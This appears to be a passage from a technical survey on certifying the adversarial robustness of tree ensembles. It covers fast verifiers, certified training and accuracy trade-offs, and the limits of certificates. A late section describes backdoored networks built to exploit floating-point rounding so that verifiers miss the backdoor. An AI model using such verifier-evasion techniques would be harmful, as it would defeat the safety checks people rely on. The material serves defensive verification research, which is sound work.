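In the 2023 experiments, the new verifier took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory to check a large-spread ensemble of 101 trees with depth 6 on all the test images of handwritten 2s and 6s. SILVA, a general verifier that is exact under ℓ∞, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and failed to decide 190 of the roughly 4,200 images within the limits of 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image.

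For boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues compared their verifier with SILVA under ℓ∞ and with the MILP under other norms. These are some of the verification times for 500 inputs. The Fashion-MNIST task is to tell T-shirts from dresses in small photographs.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | General verifier | Large-spread verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| webspam | ℓ∞, 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
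| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ∞, 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
| webspam | ℓ0, 3 features | 902 s | 2 s |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ1, 0.15 | 46 s | 4 s |

SILVA was faster than the large-spread verifier on MNIST at the smallest ε and equally fast at the two larger ones. Calzavara and colleagues had no clear explanation for this. A general verifier can be fast on a particular model, but only the large-spread verifier is guaranteed to run in linear time under ℓ∞.

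In each comparison, the general verifier ran on an ordinary model and the new verifier ran on a large-spread model of the same size. The times therefore show the combined benefit of changing the model and the verifier, but not how fast SILVA or the MILP would be on the large-spread models.

The fast check is also exact only up to the ε used in training, or slightly above it if the thresholds happen to be further apart. For larger perturbations under ℓ∞, it is still sound but only approximate. For larger perturbations under ℓ1 or ℓ2, it can be unsound, because a single change may cross thresholds in two trees. The verifier would then count that change twice and overestimate the perturbation the adversary needs.

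The method can also handle adversaries who can change only certain features. For two datasets of Twitter spam, Calzavara and colleagues let the adversary set a few easy-to-change features to any value, and checked whether this could lower the spam score by more than a fixed amount. It couldn't for any test input, and checking 63,401 links took 8 seconds.

### Training on a certified bound

Andriushchenko and Hein don't restrict the thresholds. They instead train the ensemble to do well on the tree-by-tree bound itself. If a training input has label y, equal to +1 or −1, and the ensemble gives it the score F, ordinary boosting with their loss function minimises the sum of exp(−yF) over all training inputs. They replace yF with the lowest value that the bound allows within ε. When the algorithm adds a tree, an input's loss becomes

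exp(−(B + b)) = exp(−B) × exp(−b)

where B is the bound from the existing trees and b is the new tree's worst reachable value, multiplied by y. Inputs with a weak bound so far therefore have more influence on the next tree.

For example, suppose a positive training input has x1 = 0.5 and ε is 0.2. A new stump gives +1 up to its threshold and −1 above it. If the threshold is 0.6, ordinary training counts the stump as +1, but robust training counts it as −1 because the adversary can push x1 past the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, both count it as +1. Robust training therefore favours thresholds that few training inputs can be pushed across in the harmful direction.

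Training on the bound also tightens it. When the worst leaves of different trees require conflicting changes to an input, they raise its loss even if no attack exists, so training reduces these conflicts along with real weaknesses. The bound may still be loose on new inputs, because training only makes such conflicts less likely, whereas a large-spread ensemble rules them out for every input.

For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein could train on either the exact robust loss or a bound on it, so they compared the two. Training on the bound was about four times faster on average than training on the exact loss. It gave a lower exact robust test error on four of eight datasets, a higher error on three and the same error on one.

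The 2019 paper also compares boosted trees with neural networks trained for provable robustness. The table shows the network with the lowest certified error in each comparison:

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Trees: test error | Trees: robust test error | Network: test error | Network: robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.68% | 12.46% | 1.66% | 6.12–8.05% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 14.15% | 23.17% | 14.50% | 26.60–30.70% |
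| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 58.46% | 74.69% | 50.51% | 65.23–67.96% |

The trees' robust errors come from the certificate, so they are upper bounds. The published lower bounds match them to two decimals, so the errors are exact to that precision. These errors correspond to adversarial accuracies of 87.54%, 76.83% and 25.31%.

The paper used images because no established tabular datasets existed for comparing provable defences. Boosted trees had a test error of 58% on CIFAR-10, so they are not a practical choice for classifying photographs.

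### The cost in accuracy

Designing a model to be easy to certify lowers its accuracy for some models but not for others. These results compare ordinary and large-spread ensembles under ℓ∞, at the largest ε tested in each case. REWEMA is a malware dataset. A range means that SILVA ran out of time or memory on some inputs.

| Ensemble and dataset | ε | Clean accuracy: ordinary / large-spread | Adversarial accuracy: ordinary / large-spread |
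|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96% / 92% | 50–52% / 89% |
| Voting, MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.015 | 99% / 99% | 62–72% / 94% |
| Voting, REWEMA | 0.015 | 98% / 88% | 78% / 88% |
| Voting, webspam | 0.0006 | 94% / 85% | 81% / 82% |
| Boosted, Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 97% / 97% | 47–89% / 88% |
| Boosted, MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.03 | 99% / 99% | 75–95% / 97% |
| Boosted, webspam | 0.0008 | 99% / 99% | 61–97% / 96% |

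For voting ensembles, the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs can outweigh the gain in robustness. On REWEMA, the large-spread ensemble is right on 88% of inputs with or without an adversary, while the ordinary ensemble's accuracy falls from 98% to 78% under attack. The large-spread ensemble therefore makes fewer errors only if more than half of all inputs come from an adversary who succeeds whenever possible. On webspam, the adversary's share of inputs would have to be about 90%.

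Boosted ensembles under the same restriction lost no measurable accuracy, which suggests that the main problem was how the voting ensembles were built. When Calzavara and colleagues trained both kinds with 101 trees for webspam at ε = 0.0006, the boosted ensemble had a clean accuracy of 97% and an adversarial accuracy of 96%, compared with 85% and 82% for the voting ensemble.

Under other norms, the boosted ensembles can lose up to three percentage points of accuracy, as on webspam. Under ℓ0, the adversary can set a changed feature to any value, so no two trees may share a feature at all. Large-spread models aren't always more robust than ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ1 distance of 0.15, adversarial accuracy was 66% for the large-spread model and 72% for the ordinary one.

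Training on a certified bound can also make a model less accurate on clean inputs. Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees had a higher ordinary test error than standard boosted trees on six of eight two-class datasets, by up to 4.6 points. The robust test error fell on all eight, but by widely varying amounts. On breast-cancer, it fell from 81.0% to 6.6% with no rise in ordinary test error. On a task with two kinds of traffic sign, it fell only from 6.0% to 4.7%, while the ordinary test error rose from 0.9% to 2.6%.

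Training on the bound looks much stronger against larger perturbations. In telling 2s from 6s, Andriushchenko and Hein's model had an adversarial accuracy of 96.2% at ε = 0.3, about the same as the large-spread boosted model had at ε = 0.03. Calzavara and colleagues point out that their main aim is fast verification. They suggest combining the large-spread condition with robust training, but they haven't tested this.

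## What a certificate does not guarantee

A certificate proves that a model, as the verifier describes it, makes the same prediction throughout a region around one input. To conclude that a deployed system is safe, a developer also has to assume that real adversaries stay inside that region, that the prediction is correct, that future inputs behave like the ones checked, and that the deployed program computes what the verifier describes. Any of these assumptions can fail while the proof remains valid. Certificates based on random noise also have a small chance of being wrong.

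### Changes that a norm describes badly

Most certificates for trees cover an ℓ∞ box, in which the adversary can raise or lower each feature by up to the same amount. This doesn't suit categories. Gerlach and colleagues converted categories to ordered numbers and acknowledge that this puts some further apart than others. Suppose a loan form offers five occupations, coded 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At ε = 0.3, an applicant coded 0 can claim the second occupation but not the third, although either lie takes the same effort. At ε = 0.1, the applicant can't usefully lie about occupation, because trees usually place thresholds midway between two codes, too far away for a change of 0.1 to reach.

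On the Adult dataset, Gerlach and colleagues used an ε of about 0.0033. If codes run from 0 to 1, a feature would need more than 150 categories before a perturbation of that size could reach the midpoint between two neighboring ones. The adversarial accuracies of 0.81 and 0.85 they report on this dataset therefore probably don't cover any change of category.

The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own 0-or-1 column. Switching categories changes two columns by 1 each. With thresholds at 0.5, a certificate for an ε below 0.5 again does not cover any switch between categories. A larger ε lets the adversary choose several occupations at once.

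In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of valid and invalid input changes on a boosted model that detects network intrusions. The model uses two numerical features and two categorical ones, the protocol and the connection state. It classified 99.3% of 1,000 test inputs correctly. HopSkipJumpAttack, a label-only attack, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but most of its altered inputs were impossible. Columns that can only hold 0 or 1 reached values as high as 247,739. When Silva and colleagues forced every altered input back to valid values, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions.

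The model was still not robust to A2PM, an attack that respects the format of tabular data. The attack changed 89.2% of the predictions and reduced accuracy to 11.3%. It could switch the protocol and the connection state, changes that no ℓ∞ certificate below ε = 0.5 would cover. However, Silva and colleagues checked only that each feature had a valid value, not whether the altered traffic could still carry out an intrusion.

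Values can also be valid separately but impossible together. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Its attack on neural networks learns rules that exclude such combinations from data, then adjusts the altered inputs to satisfy them. The attack succeeded up to 87.6% of the time. Earlier attacks had succeeded at most 60% of the time under the same type of rules, so much of the robustness that researchers had attributed to the rules came from weak attacks.

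Even for numerical features, the effort of changing a feature can depend on which feature it is and on the direction of the change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* points out that a spammer can buy new domain names more cheaply than rent new servers, and that malware authors can easily remove a digital signature but can hardly add one from Microsoft. In an example with four data points, a split has a robust accuracy of 75% under ℓ∞, but only 50% against an adversary who can raise one feature more easily than lower it and can hardly change the other. A split chosen for that adversary reaches 100%.

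A verifier can use a different limit for each feature. The methods for ℓ∞ work on any axis-aligned box, and the MILP can minimise any linear cost. In the three-tree example, the input (0.5, 0.5) has an r* of 0.4 under ℓ∞. If the adversary can change x1 by at most 0.05, the input is robust even when x2 can take any value. If the adversary can raise x1 by 0.2 and x2 by 0.45, the input is vulnerable, even though a certificate at ε = 0.39 would be correct.

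A verifier that ignores a rule excluding impossible inputs remains sound, because it still checks every input the real adversary can use. An attack that ignores the rule may succeed with an impossible input, in which case its empirical robust accuracy is no longer an upper bound on robust accuracy against the real adversary.

Conversely, if a rule wrongly excludes an input that can occur, the verifier may certify a vulnerable input. Ben-Tov and colleagues allow a small share of the original data to break the rules they learn, because strict rules are sensitive to unusual records. This is reasonable for an attack, but a certificate based on such rules would not cover every real input.

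Defining the right region of allowed changes is often the hardest part, and much of the research on tabular data still relies on methods developed for images. *TabAttackBench* (2025) chose image attacks that also work on tables. Other studies try to redefine what counts as a small change. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes LowProFool, an attack that concentrates its changes on features that domain experts consider unimportant. A certificate would also require a definition of a small change, which can't be derived from mathematics alone.

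### Predictions that are stable but wrong

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is a safe distance only from the nearest input with a different predicted class, not from the nearest adversarial example, as researchers often describe it. The certified input may itself be adversarial, and the nearest input with a different predicted class may then be one that the model classifies correctly.

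In the three-tree example, an adversary could move the positive input (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.96), where the model predicts the negative class. The nearest point with a positive prediction is 0.06 away, so a verifier would correctly certify that the prediction is stable within ε = 0.05 of the altered input, even though that prediction is wrong.

Cullen and colleagues also imagine a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same class with a vote share of 75%. The smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of about 0.67σ, although the classifier can't tell any two inputs apart.

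This objection doesn't apply to certified accuracy on labelled test data, which counts only correct predictions. Cullen and colleagues accept the usual description when the true class is known, as it is in most academic experiments. They are concerned about deployment, where nobody knows the true class when the model makes its prediction.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, and a verifier certifies 70 of the correct predictions and 5 of the wrong ones. About 7% of certified predictions are then wrong, compared with 20% of uncertified ones. On similar inputs, a certificate is therefore some evidence that a prediction is correct, but an adversary can look for inputs whose certified predictions are wrong.

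A system can use certificates more safely by rejecting every input it can't certify. If the adversary can move an input by at most ε, and the verifier certifies the altered input x′ at ε, the original input x must lie inside the certified region around x′. The model therefore gives x and x′ the same class. The accepted prediction may still be wrong, but the adversary didn't cause the error. In the example above, the adversary succeeded by moving the input 0.46, far more than the certified 0.05.

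This argument requires limits that are the same in both directions. If an adversary can raise a feature but not lower it, the verifier has to check the lower values that x′ could have come from. This protection also causes the system to reject some correct predictions.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that publishing certificates can help attackers, because each one marks a region where a search would be useless. This mainly concerns attackers who can't see the model, since someone with the full tree ensemble can run the verifier themselves.

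They also discuss the reply that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't provide complete protection. They accept this but think the word "guarantee" could lead users to neglect other security measures. They argue for this prediction but don't support it with a study of users.

### Inputs outside the test set

Certificates for test inputs don't cover the inputs that a model receives later. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a single decision tree and two test sets whose points lie close together. The tree is robust on 70% of the first set and 40% of the second, because more points of the second set fall near the tree's decision boundaries.

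Resilience is a proposed measure that is stricter than robustness. A classifier is resilient on an input x if it is robust on x and stable on every input in a chosen neighbourhood of x. The neighbourhood covers inputs that could have been in the test set instead. The definition requires only stability for these neighbours because nobody knows their true labels.

To check resilience, Calzavara and colleagues first analyse the model without test data and find regions in which it is stable. They then check whether the whole neighbourhood of each robust test input lies inside these regions. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so they find only part of the stable space and obtain a lower bound on resilience.

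The calculation is simpler if the adversary and the neighbourhood both use ℓ∞. Resilience with perturbation size ε and neighbourhood size η is then the same as robustness at ε + η. In the three-tree example, the input (0.5, 0.5) is robust at ε = 0.3, but its neighbour (0.5, 0.65) is not, because its x2 is only 0.25 below the threshold. The input is therefore not resilient with η = 0.15. The sum gives the same result, since 0.3 + 0.15 exceeds the input's r* of 0.4.

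Sampling theory partly addresses this concern when the test set is large and random. If adversarial accuracy is 70%, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with 10 test inputs but only 1.4 with 1,000. With 1,000 inputs in each test set, a fall from 70% to 40% would be very unlikely if both sets came from the same population. Resilience is more useful when the test set is small or when later inputs may differ systematically from it.

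No classifier that predicts more than one class can be robust on every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. Calzavara and colleagues suggest a classifier that predicts only in regions already proved stable and abstains elsewhere. One can also verify a rule that should hold for every input, such as the geotechnical rules that Kumar checked on models of earthquake damage.

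Under one of those rules, a model should not predict that the ground will slide sideways at a site with weak shaking that is more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face, such as a river bank. Only four training sites met both conditions, and none had slid. The unconstrained XGBoost model still predicted sliding, with a probability of 54%, for a site 2.501 kilometres away. A random test set would probably contain few or no such sites. Kumar's proofs cover only a stated range for each feature, but those ranges include 7,289 of the 7,291 sites in the data.

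Sensitivity is another property researchers check over the whole input space. A model is sensitive to a chosen feature, such as age, if changing only that feature can change the output by more than a set amount. Earlier tools searched for a single pair of inputs that demonstrates this. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) points out that one pair doesn't show how widespread the problem is.

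They therefore divide the input space at every threshold in the ensemble, so that the model's output is constant in each cell. Their program, XCount, estimates how many cells contain an input from which such a change is possible, with a stated error limit and confidence level. On 3,194 problems, with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, XCount was about ten times as fast as existing counting methods.

Counting sensitive cells does not measure the share of people or inputs affected. The thresholds of the three-tree example divide the unit square into six cells. Changing x1 alone can change the class only in the three cells with x2 above 0.9, which are half of the cells but cover a tenth of the square. Real inputs may be distributed even less evenly across the cells, and many cells of a large ensemble may contain none.

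*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) looks for glitches, which are places where a small increase in one feature changes the output and a further small increase changes it back. For example, an admissions model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. The three-tree example has a glitch when x2 is above 0.9, since the class goes from negative to positive to negative as x1 rises past 0.4 and 0.6.

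Glitches can help to separate faults from unavoidable decision boundaries. Chandra and colleagues searched for adversarial examples around 2,200 test inputs for a published boosted model and found them for 258. In 35 of these cases, nearby training inputs had different labels, so a change of prediction was to be expected. In 137 cases, the nearby training inputs all had the same label, and the other 86 had too few neighbours to judge. A failed robustness check therefore does not always indicate a defect.

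In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, the predicted risk dropped and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased slightly. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. However, the behavior occurs when the other features are fixed at particular values, and it is unclear whether any patient would have that combination.

Detecting glitches is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues still solved most of their problems, including some with 1,000 trees, within about an hour and a half.

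### Proofs and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat the model as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations as well as the precision.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate certificates. For an already trained network, they found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a supposedly complete verifier. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

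Careful verifiers allow for their own rounding errors, but they may still prove a statement about the real-number model instead of the deployed one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this difference in *No Soundness in the Real World*, using an MNIST network with a hidden backdoor. One neuron calculated a sum like the one above, and the result determined whether the network worked normally. One version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit.

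Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 test images with several backdoored networks:

| Trigger for the backdoor | Set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|
| A different precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

These results show that a verifier must account for how the deployed program calculates. Szász and colleagues note that if the program always uses the same order of operations, a verifier can make its bounds sound by following that order with the same precision and rounding. The results don't show how often certificates fail on ordinary networks, because the networks tested were built to make verifiers give wrong results.

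Tree ensembles need much less arithmetic than neural networks, since they only compare features with thresholds and add up leaf values. But rounding can also change the result of a comparison. For example, an input of 0.60000001 fails the test x1 ≤ 0.6 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, both numbers round to about 0.60000002, so the input passes and reaches a different leaf.

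Kumar's 32-bit rounding, which also covers the leaf values, avoids this mismatch. The solver still adds the leaf values exactly, while XGBoost rounds as it adds. This could matter when the total is extremely close to the decision boundary. The violations Kumar reports for XGBoost are not that close, since the smallest positive score among them is 0.065.

A verifier can allow for the remaining error with a small safety margin. For 100 leaf values and one constant whose absolute values add up to at most 10, the rounding error in a 32-bit sum is at most about 0.00006, whatever order the numbers are added in. Requiring the lowest score to be at least 0.0001 above the boundary would be enough.

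With the tree-by-tree bound, the verifier can instead add up the lowest reachable leaf values in the same order and precision as the deployed library. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the library's score for any allowed input can't be below this total.

The solver can also make errors. Szász and colleagues reran a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploits numerical errors in optimisation software. It misled three of the eight verifier set-ups that produced a result, and all three use optimisation. This matters for trees because the standard exact method relies on a MILP solver. Z3, the solver Kumar uses, avoids the problem by using exact arithmetic.

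### Attacks as tests of a verifier

An attack that succeeds inside a certified region shows that the certificate is wrong, so developers can use attacks to test a verifier. The attack should use the same threat model as the verifier and run on the deployed program. If it runs on the verifier's description of the model instead, the test will include any mistakes in that description.

An exact verifier that returns r* needs tests for answers that are too low and answers that are too high. For (0.5, 0.5) in the three-tree example, it should return 0.4 and an altered input such as (0.6001, 0.9001). Running the deployed model on this input confirms that the class changes, so r* can't be much above 0.4. An attack then searches for a smaller perturbation that also changes the class. Finding one would show that the verifier's answer is too high.

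These tests catch different mistakes. If the verifier allows x1 to be both above 0.6 and at most 0.4, it returns a distance that is too small, and no real input at that distance changes the class. If it skips a branch of a tree, it may return a distance that is too large, and only an attack or another verifier would reveal the error.

Random inputs are a weak test because errors are most likely near thresholds and decision boundaries. It is better to attack inputs whose r* is only slightly above ε and try values just on either side of each threshold. The leaf-combination attack is a natural choice for tree ensembles, provided that the deployed program checks the attack's final result.

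Developers can also give the verifier a model with a known fault, as Szász and colleagues did with their backdoors. For trees, this could be an ensemble small enough that developers can list every combination of leaves. The verifier should then certify none of the inputs that the list shows to be vulnerable. This also tests the method itself, and could have exposed the incorrect results of pairwise checks for targeted attacks on models with several classes.

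Passing such tests doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. Szász and colleagues ran their hardest backdoored network in eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size, and none triggered the backdoor. An attack run in any of these environments could not have exposed the backdoor, even though all ten verifier set-ups had missed it.
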